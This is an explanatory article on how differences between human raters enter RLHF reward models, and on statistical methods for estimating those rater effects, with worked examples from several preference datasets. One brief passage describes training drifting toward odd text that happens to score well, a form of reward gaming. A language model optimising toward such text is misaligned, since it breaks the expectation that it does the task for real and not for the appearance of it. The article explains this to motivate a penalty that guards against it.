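# Persistent differences between human raters in preference data, and what averaging hides

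## How raters' judgments become a reward model

Companies train chatbots partly on human judgments. People read a language model's responses and either pick the better one or score each, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict those judgments. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which is higher for responses that people would probably prefer. Developers use this number to train the chatbot or to choose among its drafts. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

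Raters, also called annotators or labelers, do not all judge alike. Some mark harshly. Some prefer long answers, lists or mild flattery, and these preferences may persist from week to week. Developers usually combine everyone's judgments into one dataset and fit a single model to it, called a pooled reward model, without using the record of who made each judgment. How a rater's tendencies affect that model depends on the details of the procedure.

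### Comparing and scoring

A rater can score a single response, for example from 1 to 5, or compare two responses to the same prompt. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps scores as secondary data. Comparisons are attractive partly because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't yet write a good one themselves.

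Raters may also grade how strongly they prefer one response. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". In its early work, the AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so forces raters to choose. Most of this detail goes unused because, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, developers reduce the graded answer to a binary one, chosen or rejected, before they train the reward model.

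*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes the version of the procedure that many later projects resemble. Raters compared short summaries of Reddit posts. Each rater first wrote down what the summaries seemed to mean, without seeing the post, and then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better than the other. The researchers trained the raters, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest. Even so, raters agreed with one another only 72% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The researchers, who had written the instructions, agreed among themselves 73% of the time on one subset of the task, so it is hard to see how careful management could have removed the disagreement.

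### From choices to scores

The usual bridge from choices to scores is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, r, and that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here exp is the exponential function and σ, the logistic function, turns any gap into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose A has a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.7. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that A will be chosen about 69% of the time. Equal scores give 50%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because the gap is still 0.8, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores after training so that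 the summaries written by Reddit users averaged zero.

In a reward model the scores come from a neural network. Stiennon and colleagues took a language model that could already summarize, added a final layer that outputs a single number, and trained it on the raters' choices. Training adjusts the network to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible:

loss = − average of log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

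Here x is the post, and the average is over all the comparisons in the data. With the earlier gap of 0.8, a vote for A adds about 0.37 to the sum and a vote for B adds about 1.17. Training on a vote for A widens the gap and training on a vote for B narrows it, and an unexpected vote changes the gap more than an expected one. If many people have judged a pair, these changes cancel out when the predicted probability that a rater prefers A equals A's share of the votes. In practice most pairs get one vote, so the network has to apply what it has learned from similar texts.

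### From scores to a chatbot

Once the reward model exists, the rest of training does not need the raters. The language model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. This repeats many times; Stiennon and colleagues ran a million such episodes.

Left to itself the process can drift toward odd text that happens to score well, so the researchers subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

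R = r(x, y) − β · log( new probability of y / old probability of y )

Here y is the response and β sets how strict the penalty is. Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.05 in their main runs. If training has made a response 20 times as likely, the logarithm is about 3 and the penalty is about 0.15, so a response with a score of 1.5 earns a reward of about 1.35. One alternative avoids this further training. It draws many responses from the unchanged language model, scores them all and keeps the best. Another, direct preference optimization, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, under the same Bradley–Terry assumption.

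Developers also have AI models make some of the comparisons instead of human raters. Lambert notes that the leading laboratories have not made public how they mix the two kinds of data.

### Where the rater drops out

OpenAI, where Stiennon and colleagues did this work, released the comparisons. Its documentation, *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), includes a sample record with a post about a car accident, two summaries, the number of the winning summary, a confidence of 8, and a "worker" field containing a string of letters and digits. The string is the rater's ID and appears in every comparison that person judged.

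The loss includes the post, the chosen summary and the rejected summary, but no index for the person who chose. If Ana picks one summary and Ben picks the other, their two votes enter the sum exactly as if a single person had changed their mind.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, call the underlying assumption "preference uniformity". The assumption is that P(A preferred to B | x, u) = P(A preferred to B | x) for every rater u, so the likely choice does not depend on who is judging. They think this may be reasonable where people broadly want the same thing, as with factual accuracy or safety, but is a poor assumption for matters of style. They also point out that developers often have rater identifiers and ignore them.

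Stiennon and colleagues used disagreement to monitor raters and to work out, for each one, how confident an answer had to be before the researchers could expect to agree with it 80% of the time. They used these thresholds only to choose the data for checking finished reward models. Leaving out the raters with poorer agreement did not improve the reward model.

Other datasets drop rater identities earlier. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists Anthropic's widely used helpfulness-and-harmlessness data as having 169,352 comparisons from 115 raters, with no breakdown by rater. Nobody outside the company can use that release to check whether any one rater's preferences were unusual.

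### Three raters and one pair

Zhang and colleagues give "I'm struggling with a loss" as an example of a prompt to which people want different replies. One possible reply is secular, about how healing takes time, and the other is religious, about the comfort of faith. Suppose the religious reply is also much longer, and three raters compare the two. Ana picks the secular reply, while Ben and Chloe pick the religious one.

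Ana found the two about equally good but had to choose one, and next week she might well choose the other. Such chance variation need not come from carelessness. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research to argue that people often give an answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever is on their mind.

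Ben chose the longer reply, and would have chosen the secular one if it had been longer. He also prefers longer replies to questions about recipes and taxes. This preference is a rater effect, a systematic difference between one rater's judgments and those of the other raters. Specifically, Ben has a large feature weight for length, meaning that a response's length affects his choices more than it affects other people's.

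Chloe is religious, and if she were grieving, she would want a reply that addresses her faith. She will choose the same way if asked again in a month. Her choice is not a mistake, because she wants something different from a chatbot than Ana does.

The data contain two votes for one reply and one for the other. Ben and Chloe appear to agree and Ana to dissent, although Ben has no view on religion and Ana has hardly any. A researcher cannot learn this from a single vote by each of them. The researcher has to show Ana the same pair twice to detect her wavering. Detecting Ben's leaning requires showing him many different pairs, including some where the longer reply is better and some where it is worse. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one judgment per comparison so they could cover more comparisons, which is sensible if disagreement is mostly chance.

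The gap also appears in newer work. *The State of HUMAINE* is a report by Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, on its own large comparison project. Its researchers tried to predict from the conversation alone which response a rater would pick, and accuracy stayed at about 66% whatever method they used. The remainder could be real signal that their methods miss, or raters choosing differently from one occasion to the next. The researchers decline to call it noise, and they have not yet run the repeat study that would distinguish these explanations.

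Repetition separates Ana from the other two. It does not separate Ben from Chloe, because both are consistent, and Chloe's taste would turn up in the statistics as a rater effect just as Ben's does. A stable difference need not be an error. Perhaps Ben takes length as a sign of effort and barely reads the text, in which case most people would want to discount his habit. Perhaps he really does get more out of longer replies, and then his case is much like Chloe's. Ghafouri and colleagues add a further possibility: a rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will pass any test of consistency, and they may not even disagree about what a good reply is. Deciding which stable differences ought to count requires asking raters for their reasons, or taking a position on what the chatbot is for. I

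t is not something that more votes can settle.

### A constant for each person

Economists have long worked with panel data, which are repeated observations of the same people. Preference data with rater identifiers have the same structure. In a panel of yearly wages, an economist can give each worker a constant, called a fixed effect, that represents everything about the worker that affects pay and doesn't change over the years, such as talent or upbringing. Economists usually want to measure something else, such as how joining a union affects pay, and they can remove the fixed effect by subtracting each worker's own average. People who study raters are interested in the fixed effect itself.

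Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each score the same 40 responses from 1 to 7, and their averages are 5.2, 5.0 and 4.2. The overall mean is 4.8, so their estimated constants are +0.4, +0.2 and −0.6. Chloe scores more severely than the other two, but we can't tell why from her constant, because it combines the effects of her temperament, her taste and her reading of the instructions. It would also be −0.6 if Chloe were right and the others were too generous.

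Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, estimate a severity constant of this kind for each of the raters who scored summaries for OpenAI. This assumes that a rater's severity stays the same. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), a paper on the statistics of rating, argues that raters may be harsher toward some subjects than others, and that their severity may shift as they work through a sequence. A constant can also describe the weight a rater gives a feature, such as how far an extra hundred words moves Ben's choice. Feature weights matter more for reward models, because a uniform habit of marking low cancels out when the same person judges both responses.

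Statisticians often treat such constants as random effects instead. They assume that the raters' constants come from a common distribution, typically a bell curve centered on zero, and estimate its width. The width describes how much raters differ in general, including raters not yet hired. Assuming a common distribution also allows shrinkage, which moves an estimate based on only a few judgments toward the group average. However, the standard version also assumes that the constants are unrelated to the other variables in the analysis. If a company sends its strictest raters the worst responses, that assumption is false, and fixed effects are safer.

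"Random" refers to how the analyst models the constants, not to how consistently Chloe rates. Many statisticians use "fixed effect" for a coefficient that everyone shares, such as the average effect of length across all raters. Economists use the term to mean nearly the opposite.

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) fit a random-effects model to the HUMAINE data. They give each chatbot an overall score plus adjustments for the rater's age group, ethnicity and politics, and estimate how much these adjustments vary. Because the adjustments are for groups, two raters with the same age group, ethnicity and politics get the same ones.

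### Data that keep the rater's identity

Studying any of this takes data in which the same rater can be found again. Four collections matter most.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored 68,371 responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers recorded each score as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. Every score is linked to the participant's pseudonymous identifier and survey answers.

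Zhang and colleagues built Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The median rater made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts, so researchers can compare how different raters judged the same material.

The OpenAI summarization data consist of the 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries described above and a set of ratings on seven-point scales. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analyze 6,312 of these ratings, which 15 raters gave to summaries of 639 news articles.

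In HUMAINE, a Prolific project, people in the United Kingdom and the United States talk to two anonymous chatbots at once and then compare them. Petrova and colleagues analyzed an earlier snapshot with 23,404 participants and 28 models. By June 2026 the project had 23,707 participants, 51 models and 50,769 votes with a clear winner. It has by far the most participants of the four, but few repeated judgments per person. Prolific counts 9,681 raters with two or more comparisons and only 2,386 with five or more.

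## Which differences between raters survive a pairwise comparison

Some differences between raters affect scores but disappear when one person chooses between two responses, while others affect both scores and choices. We can work out which from a simple model of how a rater arrives at a score.

### Subtracting one score from another

Suppose that rater j gives response A the score

s_jA = −c_j + k_j (w + d_j)·x_A + e_jA

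Here x_A lists the features of response A, such as its accuracy, its length and whether it uses bullets. The vector w holds the average weight raters give each feature, and d_j holds rater j's deviations from those averages. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. The term c_j is rater j's severity, and e_jA is chance variation. The positive number k_j describes rater j's scale use. It is large for someone who uses the whole range from 1 to 7 and small for someone who stays between 3 and 5.

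Now the same rater scores response B, and we subtract:

s_jA − s_jB = [−c_j + k_j (w + d_j)·x_A + e_jA] − [−c_j + k_j (w + d_j)·x_B + e_jB]

Both brackets contain the same −c_j, so severity cancels:

s_jA − s_jB = k_j (w + d_j)·(x_A − x_B) + (e_jA − e_jB)

Separating the common weights from the individual deviations gives

s_jA − s_jB = k_j [ w·(x_A − x_B) + d_j·(x_A − x_B) ] + (e_jA − e_jB)

If the rater picks the response with the higher score, only the sign of this difference matters. Scale use multiplies everything inside the bracket by the same positive number, so it can't change which response the rater favors. It does change how far the preference stands out from the noise. Suppose the bracket equals 1 and the noise has the form that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. A rater with a scale use of 1 then picks A 73% of the time, a rater with 2 does so 88% of the time, and a rater with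 0.5 only 62%. Someone who bunches scores in the middle may therefore look indecisive. (If the rater wavers about how good the response is, rather than about which number to write down, scale use multiplies the noise as well and cancels completely.)

The individual deviations remain, but they affect only pairs in which the two responses differ on the relevant feature. A dislike of lists, for example, makes no difference when both responses are lists. The deviations reverse the choice when d_j·(x_A − x_B) has the opposite sign from w·(x_A − x_B) and a larger magnitude.

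Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, fitted a separate offset and slope for each of 1,394 PRISM participants to convert a reward model's scores into that person's ratings. The error in predicting ratings fell by 8.58%, but the share of pairs that the model ordered correctly stayed at 68.34%. Raj proves that this share cannot change if the slopes are positive, because shifting and scaling two scores in the same way then preserves their order.

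The cancellation also hides how much a rater likes the options overall. As Cattelan (2012) points out in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, two people can make identical choices although one likes every option and the other dislikes them all. For the same reason, a rater's age or education can enter such a model only in combination with some feature of the options. In one of Cattelan's examples, 303 students in Vienna compared six foreign universities. For a management student who knows English and French, the fitted model gives a 46% chance of preferring London to Paris and a 41% chance of the reverse. For the same student without French, the estimates imply about 71% and 19%. Knowing French makes no difference to a choice between London and Stockholm.

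### A strict rater, a lenient one and one who dislikes lists

Take three responses to the same question. Two are plain text, with a usefulness of 4 and 6, and the third is a bulleted list with a usefulness of 4. For the average rater, each point of usefulness is worth one point of score, and bullets add one more. Dina is two points stricter than average and Emil is one point more lenient. Farah has average severity, but for her bullets take a point away instead of adding one, so her individual deviation is −2. Leaving out noise, and giving everyone the same scale use, their scores are:

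| | Plain, usefulness 4 | Bulleted, usefulness 4 | Plain, usefulness 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rater | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Dina | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Emil | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Farah | 4 | 3 | 6 |

Dina and Emil score every response three points apart but agree on every pair. Farah agrees with them on two of the three pairs and reverses the third, because she prefers the weaker plain response to the bulleted one. Dina's average score is 3, Emil's is 6 and Farah's is 4.3. A manager who used average scores to find unusual raters would question Dina and Emil and overlook Farah, the only one whose votes differ.

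Emil has also reached the top of the scale. If he were a point more lenient, he would give 7 to both of his favorites, and his scores would no longer show a preference that he could easily express in a comparison. Something similar happened in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), where annotators scored two responses and then compared them. When the two had equal helpfulness scores, the annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

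In the model, people compare two responses by subtracting one private score from another, which is only roughly true. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and direct comparisons of the same responses and found that the two disagreed in 58% of cases for human annotators, counting "equal" as a verdict. The disagreements tended to involve responses of similar quality. In at least one case, annotators gave the denser response a higher rating but chose the more accurate one when they saw both. So the feature weights may depend on the format, and we shouldn't assume that weights estimated from scores also hold for choices.

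### Preferring the first response, and calling a tie

Comparisons introduce a rater effect of their own. Some people may favor whichever response they see first, or last. Statisticians usually represent this with an added constant, as they do for home advantage in sport, according to *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024). Writing p_j for rater j's constant, we get

P(first response chosen) = σ( p_j + k_j (w + d_j)·(x_first − x_second) )

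The common remedy is to shuffle the order of the responses, as Cohere did in the human evaluations for its language model, *Command A* (2025). Shuffling stops position from favoring one model over another in the long run, but position still biases each vote. Suppose a response is better by a gap of 1, and the rater's constant is 1.5. The rater picks the better response 92% of the time when it comes first and 38% when it comes second. The better response still wins on average, but with 65% of the votes instead of the 73% it would get from a rater with no position bias.

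AI judges can show extreme position bias. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes an evaluator trained on replies in random order that still chose the first reply in both orders for 75.8% of pairs. Its reported accuracy of 94.9% came from a test that always put the preferred reply first. When both orders occur equally often, a judge that always picks the first text gives every text a score of 50%, as *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) notes, so any real preference it has is hidden.

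A more thorough fix is to show the same rater the same pair in both orders. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) does this with an AI judge, which is easy to run twice. With people, researchers more often randomize the order, collect many votes, and check whether raters pick the first response about half the time. Without randomization, that check is unreliable, because the better responses may have come first more often. *PerSo* (2026) warns against reading its human annotators' choices as position bias because the correct answer came second in most of the items they saw.

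The best human figures on position bias come from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which invited 530 PRISM participants back to talk to four models at once, in random positions. Participants ranked the first position best 24.1% of the time, the second 23.2%, the third 24.1% and the fourth 28.6%. Only the fourth differed significantly from the first. When GPT-4o role-played the same participants in simulated conversations, it ranked the first position best 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2%. The human bias is small on average, but the average could hide some people who favor the first position and others who favor the last.

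In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators may remember the later response better, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The annotators' individual scores favored the second response by a similar margin, but this is only weak evidence for the stronger-model explanation because annotators saw both responses while scoring.

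Raters also differ in how readily they call a tie. *iSplit LBI* (2019) gives each person a threshold, t_j. The rater picks A if the gap in A's favor is above t_j, picks B if it is below −t_j, and otherwise calls a tie. Because developers often discard ties before training, a threshold can remove a preference from the data, though it can't reverse one. Suppose Dina and Emil each have a threshold of 1.5 and Farah never calls a tie. On the pair where they disagree with Farah, Dina and Emil favor the bulleted response by only 1, so they call a tie. Without thresholds, the bulleted response would have won two votes to one. With the ties discarded, it loses one to none.

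Tie rates also depend on what raters are comparing. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds that in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots, the median tie rate is 11.4% across pairs of models, rising to 21.1% for closely matched pairs. To compare how readily two raters call ties, researchers need to show both raters comparable pairs. Wang and colleagues followed Anthropic in not allowing ties, hoping that annotators would look harder for small differences.

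Differences in how raters use a scale return when raters also say how much better a response is. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings on a scale from −3 to 3 through two vendors. One vendor's annotators mostly gave clear verdicts, with peaks near −2 and 2, while the other's ratings clustered around zero. The researchers suspect that the vendors trained people differently, but the second vendor's prompts may also have been easier. These habits matter little if developers keep only the winner. But in the earlier HelpSteer2 work, Wang and colleagues found that a loss that counts "much better" three times as heavily as "slightly better" beat the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on a reward-model benchmark, 92.7 to 91.5. Such a loss gives emphatic raters more influence, which Wang and colleagues reduce by first averaging three annotators' verdicts.

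### When severity comes back

Severity cancels only if the same rater judged both responses. Some datasets consist of separate scores, which developers turn into pairs afterward by treating the higher-scoring response as the winner. If rater j scored A and rater m scored B, and they differ only in severity, the subtraction gives

s_jA − s_mB = (c_m − c_j) + w·(x_A − x_B) + noise

Suppose A deserves a 6 and B deserves a 5, but the rater who scores A is two points stricter than the rater who scores B. A gets a 4 and B gets a 5, so B wins. Nobody preferred B, but the resulting pair looks the same as one that reflects a real preference.

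Assigning raters at random makes this mistake equally likely for every response, but it remains common. If raters' severities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, a response that is better by one point will lose about 24% of the time, even with no other noise. Nonrandom assignment is worse, because it favors particular responses. *CompanionBench* (2026), which uses AI judges, can leave out the judge from the same family as the model under test to prevent favoritism. Doing so removed a severe judge's low marks from one model's score, and that model rose from second place to first.

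PRISM avoids the problem within a conversation, since one participant scores all the responses to a prompt. But *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) warns that a person's scale can shift from one day to another, in which case the two values of c_j differ and no longer cancel.

### Fifteen experts who scored and compared

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, each scored 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, the same specialists compared 612 pairs of those paintings and could call a tie.

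Although the experts had reference paintings showing what each score meant, their mean scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of scores that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. These are large differences in severity and scale use, but some of the spread may come from the paintings, since each expert saw only one genre.

Zhao and colleagues found higher agreement for comparisons than for scores. Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone ranks the items identically, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. The gap can't come from comparisons cancelling out differences in severity, because W uses only each expert's own ranking, and marking every painting down by a point doesn't change that ranking. Coarse scores probably explain part of the gap. Five levels can't fully order 50 paintings, and an expert who gives mostly 1s and 5s leaves many of them tied. Ties may not explain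 all of it, since *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also reports better agreement for comparisons, after leaving out the pairs that a rater had scored equally.

Experts also differed from one another in the pairwise comparisons. Their tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and experts who called more ties agreed less with the consensus. The share of wins for painting A, the first option, ranged from 52.8% to 70.0%.

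That last range may reflect position bias, and a strong one for some experts, but it does not measure that bias. Zhao and colleagues describe their interface and quality checks in detail but do not report randomizing which painting was A. All five experts in a genre judged the same pairs, and the paintings came from three quality tiers. If the software drew pairs from a list with the best paintings first, A would usually be the better painting, and every competent expert would choose it more than half the time, as all fifteen did. Differences in tie rates could also widen the range, because an expert who calls many ties has fewer wins to give to either side. Each expert judged 30 pairs twice and gave the same answer between 78.3% and 93.3% of the time. Swapping the two paintings the second time would have separated a preference for A from a preference for the better painting, but Zhao and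 colleagues do not report doing so.

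## Estimating a rater's effect from repeated judgments

Suppose Farah, who dislikes lists, has compared 20 pairs of responses, and we want to know how strongly formatting affects her choices. The responses also differed in other ways, and some of her choices were nearly random. The available methods differ mainly in how much they rely on other raters' judgments.

### A separate regression for each rater

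The most direct method uses only Farah's own judgments. For each pair, let z be how much more the first response is written in prose, as opposed to lists, than the second. We standardize z, so that across the dataset it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Logistic regression then finds the constant a and the slope b that make her choices most probable under

P(first response chosen) = σ(a + b·z)

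The slope, b, is her feature weight for prose. If a is 0 and b is 0.4, a difference of one standard deviation raises the chance that she picks the more prose-like response from 50% to 60%. Analysts normally add other differences, such as length, to the formula, because otherwise b can include their effects.

The precision of b depends on the amount of information in the data. Each comparison contributes p(1 − p)z², where p is the probability that Farah picks the first response. If her choices are fairly even, p(1 − p) is about 1/4, and z² averages 1 because we standardized it. So n comparisons contribute about n/4, and the sampling variance of the slope is the inverse of that:

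V ≈ 4/n

With 20 comparisons, V is 0.2, so the standard error is 0.45. If Farah's true weight were 0.4, an estimate of 0 or 0.8 would not be surprising. With 200 comparisons, the standard error falls to 0.14.

This rule is optimistic. If one response is usually much better than the other and p is around 0.9, V is closer to 11/n. Farah also has to see pairs that differ on the feature. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes pairs of responses by 32 automatically discovered features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. At that rate, only two or three of 20 comparisons bear on a given feature. If Farah chose prose in all of them, the estimated slope would be infinite, since a larger slope would always fit a little better. Twenty judgments are also too few to estimate 32 separate weights.

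### One regression with a constant for each rater

An alternative is to pool the judgments and let raters differ only in their constants:

P(first response chosen by rater j) = σ(p_j + β·z)

All raters now have the same slope, β. Severity has cancelled, so the constant p_j is the rater's preference for the first position. If raters instead approved or rejected single responses, the same formula would apply, but z would be a feature of one response and the constant would be the rater's leniency.

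Hiring more raters adds data about β but none about the existing raters' constants, each of which is still estimated from one person's few judgments. The errors in those estimates then distort the estimate of β. Statisticians call this the incidental-parameters problem, after a 1948 paper by Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott. *Indirect Inference for Nonlinear Panel Models with Fixed Effects* (2022) illustrates it with their example of estimating a variance, which here would be how much scores vary around each rater's own mean. With T scores per rater, the obvious estimate is too low by a fraction 1/T, because each rater's estimated mean lies closer to that rater's scores than the true mean does. With two scores per rater, we would get half the true variance, even with a million raters.

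A logistic regression that fits a constant for each rater overestimates the slope. Suppose every rater judges two pairs, and the responses differ on the feature only in the second (z = 0, then z = 1). Raters who choose the first response both times, or neither time, don't affect the slope estimate, because an infinitely large constant fits them perfectly. Of those who choose it once, a share σ(β) do so in the second pair, where β is the feature's true weight. For these raters the best-fitting constant is minus half the slope, so the regression predicts a share of σ(slope/2). This matches the data only when the estimated slope is 2β, so a true weight of 0.8 would be estimated as 1.6.

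The bias shrinks as the number of judgments per rater grows. *Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effect* (Beck, 2018) cites simulations in which it becomes negligible at around 20 observations per group. *probitfe and logitfe* (Cruz-Gonzalez, Fernández-Val and Weidner, 2016) provides corrections for panels that are moderately large in both dimensions, so they wouldn't help much with two or three judgments per rater.

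With so few judgments it is better to remove the constants altogether. Take a rater who judged two pairs and chose the first response in exactly one of them. The probability that it was pair 1 is proportional to exp(p_j + β·z₁), and the probability that it was pair 2 is proportional to exp(p_j + β·z₂). When we divide one by the other, p_j cancels:

P(it was pair 1 | chosen exactly once) = σ( β(z₁ − z₂) )

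This method, called conditional logit, requires no assumption about how the constants are distributed or how they relate to the pairs that raters saw. Georg Rasch introduced the idea for educational tests in 1960, and Gary Chamberlain adapted it for economics in 1980 (Dano, Honoré and Weidner, 2025, *Binary choice logit models with general fixed effects*).

Conditional logistic regression doesn't estimate the raters' constants, so it can't identify the raters who favor the first position. It also discards raters who always picked the same position. An ordinary linear regression keeps them, but Beck shows that this pulls the slope toward zero. One of Beck's examples estimates the effect of democracy on whether a national leader has a graduate degree, and 190 of its 1,146 observations came from countries that never had such a leader. The estimated effect was 26 percentage points with those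 countries included. Without them it was 29.5, almost the same as the 29.7 from a logistic regression.

Conditional logit removes each person's constant but assumes that everyone has the same slope. Removing individual slopes as well is harder. Dano and colleagues consider a model in which each person has their own constant and their own trend over time. A linear regression can eliminate both with three observations per person, but in a logit model three are generally not enough to determine the common coefficients. Eliminating the slopes also wouldn't help us estimate Farah's.

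### Letting the slopes vary

The random-slopes model gives each rater a slope but assumes that the slopes come from a common distribution. Movva and colleagues use this version:

P(first response chosen by rater j) = σ(α + β_j·z + γ·ℓ), with β_j ~ N(β, τ²)

Here ℓ is the difference in length and γ is its effect. The slopes follow a normal distribution with mean β and standard deviation τ, so τ measures how much the feature's effect varies between raters. Analysts can fit all the parameters at once. Movva and colleagues instead ran a separate regression for each rater, then combined the slopes and standard errors.

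The second stage has to allow for noise in the raw estimates, whose variance is τ² + V if the errors are unrelated to the true weights. The largest τ that Movva and colleagues found was 0.42, for prose as opposed to lists, so τ² is 0.176. With 20 comparisons per rater, V is 0.2, and the raw estimates would have a variance of 0.376, more than twice the true variance. Their standard deviation would be 0.61 instead of 0.42. Even if every rater had exactly the same weight, the estimates would have a standard deviation of 0.45, and that spread would be easy to mistake for differences in taste.

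Raj uses the simplest correction, subtracting the average sampling variance from the variance of the raw estimates and replacing a negative result with zero. Movva and colleagues apply two more refined methods and get largely the same answer from each about which features divide raters most. They also get similar answers from two separate halves of the rater pool. This suggests that the results don't depend heavily on the choice of raters, but testing whether an individual rater's weight lasts requires splitting each rater's judgments.

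Subtracting the noise requires an estimate of its variance, and the usual formulas assume that this variance is the same for every observation. That assumption is doubtful when some raters are more careless than others. *Leave-out estimation of variance components* (Kline, Saggio and Sølvsten, 2018) avoids it by predicting each observation from a regression that omits that observation. The omitted observation's error can't affect the prediction, so comparing the observation with its prediction gives an unbiased estimate of its noise variance.

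A cruder method works for a similar reason. It estimates each rater's weight twice, once from the odd-numbered comparisons and once from the even-numbered ones, and takes the covariance of the two estimates across raters. The errors in the two halves are independent, so V drops out and τ² remains. The method of Kline and colleagues uses the data more efficiently, but it applies to linear regressions, so an analyst with binary choices would have to accept a linear approximation. It also needs at least three observations per rater to estimate the spread of slopes.

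### Shrinking an estimate toward the average

Once we have estimates of β and τ, we can improve the estimate for each rater by combining it with the average:

shrunken estimate = w·b_j + (1 − w)·β, where w = τ² / (τ² + V)

The weight w is the share of the variance in the raw estimates that comes from real differences between raters. We rely almost entirely on the rater's own data when V is small, and mostly assume that the rater is like the others when V is large.

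In the data of Movva and colleagues, the average weight for prose was −0.37, meaning that raters generally preferred lists. Suppose Farah's raw estimate is +0.40. If it comes from 20 comparisons, w is 0.176/0.376, or about 0.47, and the shrunken estimate is −0.01. If it comes from 200, w is about 0.90 and the shrunken estimate is 0.32. The estimate of −0.01 has a standard error of about 0.31, so after 20 comparisons we can't tell whether Farah prefers prose, prefers lists, or is indifferent.

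Estimating a rater's effect takes more data for features on which raters differ less. The table compares the prose feature with one for which τ is 0.22, the second-largest value Movva and colleagues found. The middle row is for the median number of comparisons per rater in Community Alignment.

| Comparisons per rater | V | w if τ = 0.42 | Raw variance ÷ true variance | w if τ = 0.22 | Raw variance ÷ true variance |
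|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 2.1 | 0.19 | 5.1 |
| 67 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 1.3 | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 0.71 | 1.4 |

*Assessing Inter-Rater Reliability with Heterogeneous Variance Components Models* (Martinková, Bartoš and Brabec, 2022) defines reliability as the same ratio, the variance of the true values divided by the total variance. This is also the correlation to expect between two independent measurements of the same things. So if we estimated each rater's weight for prose from 20 comparisons in March and another 20 in April, the two sets would correlate at only about 0.47, even if nobody's preferences had changed. A low correlation over time is therefore weak evidence that preferences changed, unless we know how noisy the estimates are.

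Shrunken estimates are better guesses about individual raters, but they vary less than the true weights. With 20 comparisons, their standard deviation would be about 0.29, compared with 0.42 for the true weights and 0.61 for the raw estimates. τ is therefore a better measure of how much raters differ than the spread of either set of estimates.

Analysts can also shrink raters' slopes while fitting the regression, by adding a penalty for slopes far from the average. The penalty keeps a rater's slope finite even if the rater chose prose every time. Movva and colleagues use such a penalty to estimate weights for individual raters, but only for a few selected features, because Community Alignment has too few judgments per rater to support many individual weights.

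These estimates depend on rater effects roughly following a bell curve. If half the raters love lists and half hate them, shrinkage moves both groups' estimates toward an average that describes nobody. A single τ can also be wrong for particular groups. Martinková and colleagues let both the real variance and the noise depend on characteristics such as experience. If novices were noisier, such a model could shrink their estimates more than those of experienced raters.

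### Why raters need to judge the same responses

With scores, we also have to separate the rater from the response. If Ana gives an average of 6 and Ben an average of 4, Ben may be stricter, or he may have had worse responses. Labor economists have a similar problem with wages. A firm may pay well because it is generous or because it employs people who would earn a lot anywhere. The standard model, which John Abowd, Francis Kramarz and David Margolis published in 1999, is

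log wage = worker effect + firm effect + effects of measured characteristics + noise

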